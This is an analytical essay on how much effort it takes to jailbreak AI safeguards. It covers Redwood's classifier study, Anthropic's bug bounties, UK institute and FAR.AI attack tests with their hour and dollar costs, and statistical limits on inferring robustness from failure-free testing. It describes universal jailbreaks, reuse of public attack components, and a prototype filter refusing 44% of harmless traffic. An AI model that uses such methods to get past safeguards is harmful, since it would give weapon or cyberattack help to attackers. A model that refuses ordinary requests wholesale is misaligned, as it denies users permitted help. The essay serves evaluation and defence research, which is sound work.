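dmz argued that the disappointing outcome did not show that adversarial training fails, because poor choices in the experiment could explain it. The model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 counterexamples. The team retrained it only once while contractors were attacking with the tool, so they could go on using tactics that frequent retraining might have shut down. And since most of the training examples were borderline, it was no surprise that blatant failures survived.

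The definition of injury was also so broad that a classifier could fail simply by misunderstanding a scene. Ziegler told Filan that he wished the team had trained the classifier on a broad definition and tested it against a narrower one, which would have left a safety margin. dmz wanted future experiments to use catastrophes that only a competent system can cause, because a model capable enough to cause such a catastrophe should also be able to learn to avoid it.

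A comment by Quintin Pope under the post gave some support to the explanation based on model size. Pope tried the exploding-eyes example on GPT-3, a much larger model. GPT-3 missed the injury when asked about it directly, but found it when told to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that a different model's success was unsurprising, because the example had been built to defeat Redwood's classifier, and that what mattered was how easily someone could defeat the new model using the same tools. Nobody in the discussion had tried that.

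The team's explanations are plausible, and the poor fit to the training examples gives some support to the one about model size. But the team never tested them by repeating the experiment. When another commenter asked why the project had ended, dmz answered that the team would learn more quickly from simpler tasks and that the changes would have meant starting almost from scratch. So the study does not show how much a better campaign would achieve. It does show that a developer can train on thousands of counterexamples, measure a real doubling in the time testers need, and still have a filter that accepts an explicit description of a death.

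### Could repeated campaigns keep doubling the time?

Suppose a developer wants a tester with the tool to need 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work, to find one counterexample. That is about 23,000 times the 26 minutes that Redwood reached. If each further campaign like Redwood's doubled the time, the developer would need about 15 more, which would bring the time to about 14,200 hours.

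Each campaign would take longer than the last, however, because testers would need more time to find each training example. Redwood's third round yielded about 3,000 real counterexamples. If each later campaign needed that many, and finding each one took as long as it did when the campaign began, the next campaign would use 1,300 hours of testers' time. The fifteenth would use about 21 million hours, roughly 10,000 working years. To build a system that takes 10,000 hours to break, the developer would need testers to break versions nearly that strong thousands of times. A model that learned more from each example would reduce the total hours, but the time needed to find each example would still double from one campaign to the next.

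The study offers only limited support for constant doubling. The time per counterexample rose with each of the three added sets of attack data. Within the third round, it also rose from 13 minutes to 22 after the team retrained the classifier halfway through. But the comparison within the third round was less controlled, and the three rounds used different kinds of attack, so these results don't show that repeating the same campaign would multiply the time by the same factor each time.

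A single increase from 13 minutes to 26 fits other patterns equally well. If each campaign adds 13 minutes, reaching 10,000 hours would take about 46,000 campaigns. The gains might shrink after the easiest faults are gone, or grow once a larger model can reliably recognize an injury. Even if the growth is by a constant factor, the study does not determine that factor precisely. The interval for unaided testers is 1.5 to 3.5, so the number of further campaigns needed could be between about 8 and 25.

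The calculation also holds the attackers' skill and tools fixed. A tool that saves 41% of the time, as Redwood's did against the final classifier, cancels about three-quarters of a doubling in the time needed to break the system, and AI systems that attack on their own could save far more. The contractors' average also doesn't show how long the best attacker would need. The 26-minute figure comes from contractors who kept returning to a few tactics. A developer who repeated the campaign 15 times with the same people might end up with a system that they need 10,000 hours to break but that a newcomer could break in an afternoon.

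## How much effort it takes to break current systems

In 2022, contractors using Redwood's tool needed 26 minutes to defeat the repaired version of a small classifier. AI companies now protect their chatbots with several layers of much stronger safeguards, and both the companies and outside groups have measured how long it takes to get past them. Experts still usually break the best-defended systems, but they now need hours or days instead of minutes.

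### Cost to break as a measure

In older branches of security, engineers rate a system by the effort needed to defeat it, which they call its work factor. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Trying every key would break the cipher in principle, but it is infeasible in practice. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers judge language models by the same standard, asking whether an attack is feasible on a realistic budget as well as whether it is possible.

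Nobody can calculate a chatbot's work factor, the effort needed to break it, in advance. With a cipher, a wrong key gives no hint of the right one, so the number of possible keys determines how long the search takes unless someone finds a flaw. Attackers can learn from a chatbot's refusals and partial answers, and one attacker may need ten attempts where another needs ten thousand. Researchers therefore have to measure the effort by attacking the system themselves or paying others to do it, and the result depends on who the attackers are.

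The measured effort also depends on the unit. Testers' hours reflect skill and ingenuity, but an expert achieves more in an hour than a beginner. Queries are easy to count, and each suspicious one gives the developer a chance to notice the attacker. Computation allows a fair comparison between automated attacks, but it leaves out the time people spent inventing them. Dollars can cover labour, queries and computation together, but only if someone prices each, and those prices change.

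Even a figure in hours can be ambiguous. It may cover a whole campaign, including the work of people who failed to break the system, or only the time taken by the person who succeeded, which may be a small part of that total.

### Public contests and bounties, 2024 to 2025

Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, opened a public contest called the Arena in September 2024, offering prize money to people who could make chatbots break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) gives rough figures recalled by Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson. By his account, open models from Chinese laboratories often took contestants only minutes to break. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break those too within about a day.

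Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. It trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty and asked them to find a single method that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give.

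*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic considered 183 of them active and paid out $95,000. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six.

Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software error that let a short stretch of text through after the filter had flagged a problem. They did not count it against the classifiers, though the error would have been just as useful to a real attacker as a flaw in the classifiers themselves.

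The prototype was also much too strict for general use, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. A filter that blocked everything would be impossible to break, so the effort needed to break a system means little unless we also know how often it refuses harmless requests.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a model guarded by the classifiers for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's own account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, so a test that ended then would have recorded no complete success. Four participants succeeded in the last two days, and one of them, a two-person team, had a universal jailbreak.

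Neither winner can have spent more than 168 hours on the demonstration, far less than 3,700, because it lasted only seven days. They also had advantages that criminals would lack. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them.

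### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that worked on requests about biological misuse. This took 10 minutes for the first system, because the expert could find and use a weakness that was already public. For the second, it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

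The institute doesn't name the systems, so they may come from different developers, which could explain part of the difference. The figures come from one test of each system, so they don't show that the whole industry became 40 times harder to attack in six months. The institute stresses that progress has been uneven. Some recent systems still fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up. Within a single model, experts needed much less time for other kinds of harmful request than for biological ones.

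The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The forbidden information it extracted with these jailbreaks was nearly as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. It compared models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to contestants' attacks in the Agent Security Challenge, a public attack competition on which it published a paper with Gray Swan. Differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into defences.

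### Anthropic's later classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports the results of bounty hunters' attacks on four successive versions of Anthropic's filters. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and as a universal jailbreak if it got the model to answer all eight.

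The first version had the same design as the 2025 prototype but refused less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic. Over 695,000 queries, testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in it. Four of these were universal, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours each. The prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attack, but it was too strict to be usable. This difference in strictness is probably a large part of why the first version was easier to break, though the underlying models also differed.

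The second version judged each answer together with the question that led to it. Testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and the only universal one took 100 hours to find. The third version added a first filter to save computation. Bounty hunters found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, none of them universal. According to a footnote, however, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

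The fourth version, meant for everyday use, also uses signals from inside the model. In about 1,736 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues call this their strongest result, and it has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query. But the evidence for an improvement is thin. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

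### The UK institute's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that the same UK institute found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak succeeded on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model worked through many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

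OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes more than a month of attacks by four private testing organisations, and an automated search that used the equivalent of over 700,000 GPU hours on one widely used type of chip. The best jailbreak the search found at first let an attacker solve 10% of the tasks in a test of hacking ability. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, an attacker using the same jailbreak could solve none of them.

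The UK institute took part in several rounds of testing, and OpenAI made repairs after each. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours, and these jailbreaks didn't seem to weaken the model's hacking skills. OpenAI worked to block the specific methods before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

The institute's testers had unusual access: they could read the exact wording of the policy that the safeguards enforced and the reasoning of the model that enforced it, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker would see none of this and would presumably need longer. This access helped OpenAI learn about more weaknesses in the time available, but it makes the hours the testers took a less reliable guide to how long a criminal would need.

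### A price in dollars

Developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, which doesn't show how it compares with a competitor's. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tried to provide a common scale in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, built software that recombines them automatically, and then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under identical conditions.

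FAR.AI counts a method as a universal jailbreak if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cyberattacks. It defines the cost to break a model as what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak using FAR.AI's software. For Grok 4.5, this cost was $58 for a method that worked in every domain tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and estimated that finding one with its software would cost more than $14,000.

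The low prices are better supported than the $14,000 figure because this software did break Grok 4.5, and some of the successful attacks used components that can be found online in about fifteen minutes. The $14,000 figure comes from an unsuccessful search, so it applies only to attackers who search in the same way. FAR.AI wrote that the figure "is not a certificate of safety". Its researchers withheld some attacks and assumed an attacker who puts in little effort. When they added real expertise, the number of universal jailbreaks for some models rose about tenfold. The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

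### Autumn 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of tests, automated attackers conversed with the model and adjusted their approach to its answers. OpenAI scored the results by the number of attempts an attacker was allowed, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. This score is closer to worst-case performance than an average over single attempts. Astra improved on earlier models, even though OpenAI had not used these attackers in its training.

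In a separate article on Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of prompts can account for part of such a gap. For the fixed tests in the system card, OpenAI had its attackers write prompts that would defeat earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. The card's jailbreak tests also cover only the model, without the filters used in normal operation, so their results can't be compared with the UK institute's figures in hours.

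Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October with $300,000 in prizes for a contest on AI agents, systems that browse the web and carry out tasks. Fredrikson told Kahn that models had become substantially more robust since 2024. He also said that testing agents takes more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The best contestant in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. If capable testers are becoming scarcer, a system may go unbroken for a long time in a public contest partly because fewer of them took part.

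### Risk-compute curves

A single success rate doesn't show how quickly an attack works. If one model fails on the first attempt and another on the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts scores both as failures. Ehghaghi and colleagues proposed risk-compute curves to show the difference.

One way to measure this effort is to take a set of harmful requests and run an attack on the target model for each one, for up to λ steps. The risk at budget λ is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded by then. The computation at budget λ is the average used per request, including what it takes to generate the target model's answers and run the program that judges them. Plotting risk against computation as λ increases gives a curve, which can be summarised by the computation at which the risk first reaches 50%.

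They measured computation in TFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, under three kinds of attack.

| Attack on Qwen2.5 7B | Computation to reach 50% risk | Success rate after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Search using the model's internal calculations | 399.7 TFLOPs | 73% |
| Rewording by a second language model | 38.9 TFLOPs | 97% |
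| Ready-made templates | 22.8 TFLOPs | 94% |

The least computationally demanding attack needed about one-eighteenth as much computation as the most demanding one, and it succeeded more often. Someone who tested the model only with the most demanding attack would greatly overestimate the computation needed to break it, because an attacker can use the least demanding method that works.

An improvement in robustness can mislead in the same way. Qwen2.5 7B took 20 times as much computation to break as the smallest model in its family with the compute-intensive attack, but only 2.8 times as much with the templates. An attacker with access to both can use the templates, so the smaller increase is the one that applies.

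These amounts of computation are tiny, since a modern data-centre chip can do 22.8 trillion operations in a small fraction of a second. The models were small and had no outside filters, so the numbers can't be used to estimate the effort needed to break a commercial system. They also leave out the work of the people who invented the templates.

### Why the figures cannot simply be compared

Each measurement in the next table answers a different question.

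| Test | Attackers | Subject | What counted as success | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's demonstration | Members of the public with an automatic grader | Chemical weapons | Detailed answers to all eight questions | One success in about 3,700 hours of combined work |
| Cunningham and colleagues, second version | Bounty hunters | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Half the detail of an unguarded model on all eight questions | 100 hours for the person who succeeded |
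| UK institute, later of two systems | An expert | Biological misuse | A high rate of compliance with forbidden requests | Over 7 hours |
| UK institute, GPT-5.5 | Experts | Cyberattacks | Forbidden answers to every request supplied | 6 hours |
| UK institute, GPT-5.6 | Experts who could see how the safeguards judged each attempt | Cyberattacks | A universal jailbreak | Often a matter of hours |
| FAR.AI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Automated software | Several domains | Over three quarters of requests in a domain | None found; over $14,000 estimated |

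The two results for GPT-5.6 seem to conflict. If an expert charging $300 an hour needed a working day, the jailbreak would cost $2,400, far less than FAR.AI's estimate of more than $14,000. Both results can be right, because the UK institute's experts could invent new methods and had detailed feedback, while FAR.AI's software recombined known methods. OpenAI also repaired the weaknesses that the institute reported before launch, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger system. A buyer who saw only the leaderboard would think the model much safer than would a buyer who read only the institute's findings.

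The effort also depends heavily on the subject of the request. Hackers and defenders make many of the same requests, so a developer can't block these as strictly as requests about nerve agents. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation needed to break a single model varied up to fivefold between categories of harm. The institute took six hours to break GPT-5.5, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was easier to break than the system that took seven hours, because that system was tested with questions about biology.

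Whether a system counts as broken can depend on the threshold for a successful attack. Anthropic's fourth set of classifiers had no reported failure if an attack must get eight answers out of eight, but it had one after 30 hours if more than five are enough. The dispute over the withdrawal of Fable 5 concerned a still narrower kind of failure, which would not count under either threshold.

The quality of the answers matters too, because some jailbreaks make a model less competent. An attacker who breaks a system with little effort but gets wrong answers has gained little. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. However, the UK institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 did not appear to reduce the model's ability.

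Comparisons are most reliable when one group attacks several systems with the same methods and the same definition of success. FAR.AI's ranking of four models meets that condition. Anthropic's tests of four versions of its classifiers roughly meet it, although the company changed the questions and payments partway through. Such comparisons can show which system is harder to break, but the absolute effort required still depends on the attackers.

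### The case that a high cost is enough

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers should aim to make attacks too resource-intensive for realistic attackers, and need not aim for perfect robustness. A bank vault works the same way, since a determined crew could open it, but not before the police arrived. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI similarly says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it tries to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

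The argument is strongest where serious harm requires many steps. OpenAI expects a damaging cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and it expects someone developing a biological weapon to need repeated help fixing problems. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker would face a long series of refusals, any of which might lead to a ban.

Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model based on their most successful tester, who got detailed answers to six questions out of ten. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting detailed help at each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting it at every step is 0.6%. They warned that the model is only illustrative. It also assumes that the steps are independent, which is false for an attacker with a universal jailbreak, because a method that has worked on the first few steps will probably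 work on the rest. This is why both companies concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

Safeguards that delay attackers are useful even if they eventually break. The UK institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when criminals can easily use it. If safeguards hold for a year, software companies have a year to fix flaws that the model can find. A developer can include this delay in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, without claiming that nobody will ever break it.

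How much money and work it must take to break a system before attackers are deterred depends on what they stand to gain. OpenAI's planning scenarios include a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into the international banking system. Neither $14,000 nor 100 hours of skilled work would deter a gang planning such an attack, though either might deter a teenager. The main protection against well-funded attackers is the chance that the developer notices them during those 100 hours. The tests measured the hours but mostly not the chance of being noticed, because bounty hunters had permission to attack.

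Attackers can also switch to a system that is cheaper to break, so a high cost to break Fable 5 protects the public only from help that isn't available from cheaper ones. If Grok 4.5 is capable enough for an attacker's purpose, the attacker needs to spend only $58 to break it.

### Shared and reused methods

All these figures are for the effort of finding a method. Using one that somebody else has found can take almost no effort. In the UK institute's ten-minute result, for example, the expert applied a weakness that was already public. If one person spends 100 hours finding a universal jailbreak and shares it with 49 others, the effort averages two hours each. Sharing works because everyone who uses a chatbot faces the same safeguards. Ciphers have less of this problem, because the key to one person's messages doesn't open anyone else's.

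Developers can block a jailbreak once they learn of it. Publishing one on a forum alerts the developer as well as other attackers, so widely shared methods on closed systems may not last long. A small group that keeps its method private is harder to stop. Developers can't block attacks on models whose weights anyone can download. According to the UK institute, attackers can cheaply remove such a model's refusal training and turn off its filters, and the developer can't fix copies it no longer controls.

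Attackers can also sometimes reuse methods developed on one model against another. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on one open model and tried them on a different one, Qwen3 8B. This reuse took little effort, but the attacks succeeded on only 15% of requests. FAR.AI had more success recombining public methods against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that reuse works best where developers have left known weaknesses open.

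The effort needed to keep breaking a closed system depends on how quickly the developer discovers a jailbreak and how long attackers need to find a replacement. If a jailbreak takes an expert six hours to find and works for a month, everyone who has it gets a month of access from those six hours. If the developer blocks it within a day, attackers have to repeat that work daily, though automated tools may shorten it. The UK institute's repeated success against GPT-5.6 suggests that skilled people with inside information can find replacements within hours. Anthropic's demonstration could not show how long a jailbreak would last in normal use, because the company deliberately left the classifiers unchanged.

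## What can be inferred when testers find nothing

Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5 ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. More testing can guarantee robustness only if a result like this shows that the remaining counterexamples are rare or hard to find. We can assess this with a simple formula, but it relies on assumptions that attackers have every reason to violate.

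### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails a random test with probability p. It passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would have made the clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After n clean tests, then, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. A hundred clean tests still allow a failure rate of 3%, and showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean tests. At five minutes per attempt, human testers would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work for one person.

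Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% confidence level means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this system's failure rate is below the bound. To work that out, an assessor also needs to know how likely it was, before the test, that the system was good.

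The rule also applies to hours of testing. If attackers succeed at a constant rate of λ times per hour, the chance of no success in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. Finding nothing in 1,000 hours is therefore still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as one success every 333 hours. If equally skilled attackers then spent 10,000 hours on the system, or ten hours each for a thousand people, they could expect up to 30 successes.

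### How attackers break the assumptions

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, that the success rate stays constant, and that later attacks come from the same distribution as the tests.

When testers write 3,000 messages by rewording 30 ideas, their tests aren't independent, because a filter that blocks one version of an idea will probably block most of the others. The evidence may amount to little more than 30 tests, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate near 10% instead of 0.1%. Attackers benefit from this too, because once one wording gets through, its variations often do as well.

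The success rate changes because attackers learn. In Anthropic's public demonstration in 2025, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. If participants spread their 3,700 hours evenly over the week, they worked for about 2,600 hours without a success. The rule of three would then have put the expected number of successes in the last two days at no more than 1.2, but four participants succeeded. Some of the delay was unavoidable because eight questions take time to work through, but that is also a reason not to expect a constant rate.

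The assumption about the distribution is the hardest to defend. An attacker who discovers the one odd wording that gets past the weapon filter can use it every time, however rarely it came up in the tests. Redwood's repaired classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries in ordinary stories, yet contractors with a tool could defeat it every 26 minutes. More tests of the same kind reduce 3/n but don't solve this problem.

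### Systems that must almost never fail

Engineers ran into the limits of failure-free testing long before anyone tested chatbots. A common requirement for critical equipment on airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini thought this reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

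In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that only just meets it fails once every ten billion hours on average, so engineers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and such systems were so expensive that they could rarely test more than ten.

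Faster testing helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a day, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the average testing time falls to 1.3 years. Flight-control software gains nothing, because it already handles about ten inputs a second in normal use. Developers can test a chatbot on many conversations at once, but the public also uses it on a vast scale. To be 95% confident that N uses will cause less than one failure on average, developers need 3N tests without a failure, so they would have to test the system three times as much as people will use it.

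Littlewood and Strigini also calculated the chance that a clean run will continue. If an observer starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of 1,000 more is 50%, and the chance of 10,000 more is 9%. They admitted that nobody starts out that ignorant, but argued that no reasonable change to the starting assumption would close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

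Other writers have cited the 1993 paper as proof that testing can never support a claim stronger than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had set no general limit, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini thought the main doubts would now be whether the test equipment worked properly and whether the program judging the results could recognise a failure. The same doubts apply when developers use one AI system to attack another and a third to grade the answers.

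### Adding evidence from before the test

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. Bayesian methods combine this prior evidence with the test results, which can reduce the amount of failure-free testing required.

Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. Suppose an assessor is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, perhaps because engineers have separately verified a simple system that brings it to a safe stop. For the other 10%, Zhao and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the car is only just too dangerous and so is very hard to tell from an acceptable one.

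The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe and needs odds of 19 to 1, so the clean run only has to improve the odds by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts only 10% sure has odds of 1 to 9, so the clean run must improve them by a factor of 171. That takes 476 million miles, far more than the rule of three requires.

Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the amount of testing needed, but only for someone who already has good reason to trust the system. Littlewood and Strigini gave an extreme example in which an observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours. In the most favourable case they showed, the observer had to put this chance at about 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

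For jailbreaks, past experience gives little reason for confidence, because the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. If an assessor sees only a 1% chance that a new system is 100 times harder to break than it needs to be, the same method would require a run of testing without a successful jailbreak about two and a half times as long as the rule of three requires.

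Zhao and colleagues also considered what happens when developers change a system after testing it. Suppose the old version of the car has driven the full 69 million clean miles. The new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own if the assessor is 99% sure that it is no worse than the old one, but about 170 million if the assessor is only 80% sure. Even a small doubt about the change can therefore add a lot of testing. The same arithmetic would apply to a chatbot whose developer retrains a classifier after the testers have finished.

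### When a longer clean run lowers confidence

More failure-free tests can make a careful assessor less confident that a system is reliable. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied an assessor who suspects that the tests may not be independent. In their example, the assessor starts 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 tests, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Failure-free tests raise the assessor's confidence at first, but if the assessor gives any weight to the possibility that results tend to repeat, confidence eventually falls.

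A very long run of tests without a failure can be a sign that the testing is flawed. A system that fails once in 100,000 independent tests has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million of them. If a million tests find no failures, the more likely explanation may be that the tests were too easy or that failures went unnoticed. In either case, the run is weak evidence of how the system will perform in use. A red team that keeps trying the same few ideas would produce a run like this, and so would an automatic grader that can't recognise a harmful answer.

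The calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes the worst case that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. There is also an exception for systems that might have no faults at all. A perfect system would never fail a test, so confidence keeps rising as clean results accumulate, but it levels off short of certainty because clean results alone can't distinguish a perfect system from a worthless test. Salako and Zhao had in mind the simple protection systems in nuclear reactors. The exception is little help with chatbots, whose developers say they expect more jailbreaks to exist.

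### Many flaws of different sizes

A clean run usually comes after testers have found some flaws and developers have repaired them. Even if every repair works, progress slows because testers soon find the flaws that cause frequent failures, and the remaining flaws cause failures less often and take longer to find.

Littlewood and Strigini illustrated this with test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly 12 times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

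In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the security engineer Ross Anderson gave a more general account. Suppose testers find a particular flaw at an average rate of r times per hour. The chance that they haven't found it after t hours is e^(−rt), so its average contribution to the remaining failure rate is re^(−rt). Testers have almost certainly found any flaw with r much larger than 1/t, and a flaw with r much smaller than 1/t adds very little. Suppose also that flaws are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many take 10 to 100 hours to find as take 100 to 1,000. The contributions then add up to a remaining failure rate of about K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the system.

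In Christiano's toy model, each failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, so here too testers should expect the next failure to take about as long to find as they have already spent testing.

If the remaining failure rate falls as 1/t, developers who want attackers to need ten times as many hours must test for ten times as long. Attackers as a group can easily put in more hours than the testers did. But in Anderson's model, if inside access lets testers find every flaw ten times as fast as outsiders can, outsiders succeed at a rate of only K/(10t) after t hours of testing. This advantage is a good argument for the inside access that the UK institute's testers had to GPT-5.6, though it disappears if attackers get tools that make them equally fast.

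The 1/t pattern is only a rough guide because it depends on how the flaws are spread. Even if each repair brings a larger improvement, testing can still take too long. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value on average. To reach the standard for airliners, developers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

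### Anderson's attacker and defender

Testing helps least when a system has a huge number of flaws that are all extremely rare. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) describes a hypothetical large program with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Together they turn up once in 1,000 hours, so an attacker who spends that long testing can expect to find one.

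The defender has far more resources and gets ten million hours of testing a year. At one bug per 1,000 hours, this testing finds about 10,000 bugs in the first year, or 1% of the total, so the chance that they include the attacker's bug is about 1%. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but these figures don't follow from its own assumptions.) Although the defender has put in 10,000 times as many hours as the attacker, fixing every bug found would raise the average time the attacker needs to find one only from 1,000 hours to about 1,010. The defender would need three billion hours of testing to have a 95% chance of finding one particular bug.

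The example also shows that finding no flaws reveals little about how many there are. A tester who spends 1,000 hours on this software has a 37% chance of finding nothing, even though it contains a million bugs. The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often testers using the same methods will find a flaw, not on the number of flaws.

Anderson considered several ways the defender's position might improve. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, in which case the attacker needs 100,000 hours and must recruit about 100 helpers. But the defender's chance of having found any particular bug is still only 1%. The defender would benefit much more if a single repair removed a large share of the bugs at once, or if the part of the system that has to be secure were small enough to check completely.

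Anderson made up the numbers in his example for illustration, and nobody knows whether a chatbot's jailbreaks are a million separate flaws or many versions of a few. If most share a few causes, the defender is in a much better position than in the example. But developers can't learn which is true just by counting hours of testing that found nothing.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Testers can sometimes estimate how much they have missed from how often their findings repeat. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this from wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose testers have collected 500 successful attacks and sorted them by method, and 40 of the methods appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next successful attack will use a new method is 40/500, or 8%.

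An attack picked at random from the 500 has an 8% chance of being the only example of its method, in which case it would have been new to someone who had seen the other 499. If nearly every method has already appeared several times, testers have probably seen most of the methods this kind of testing will find.

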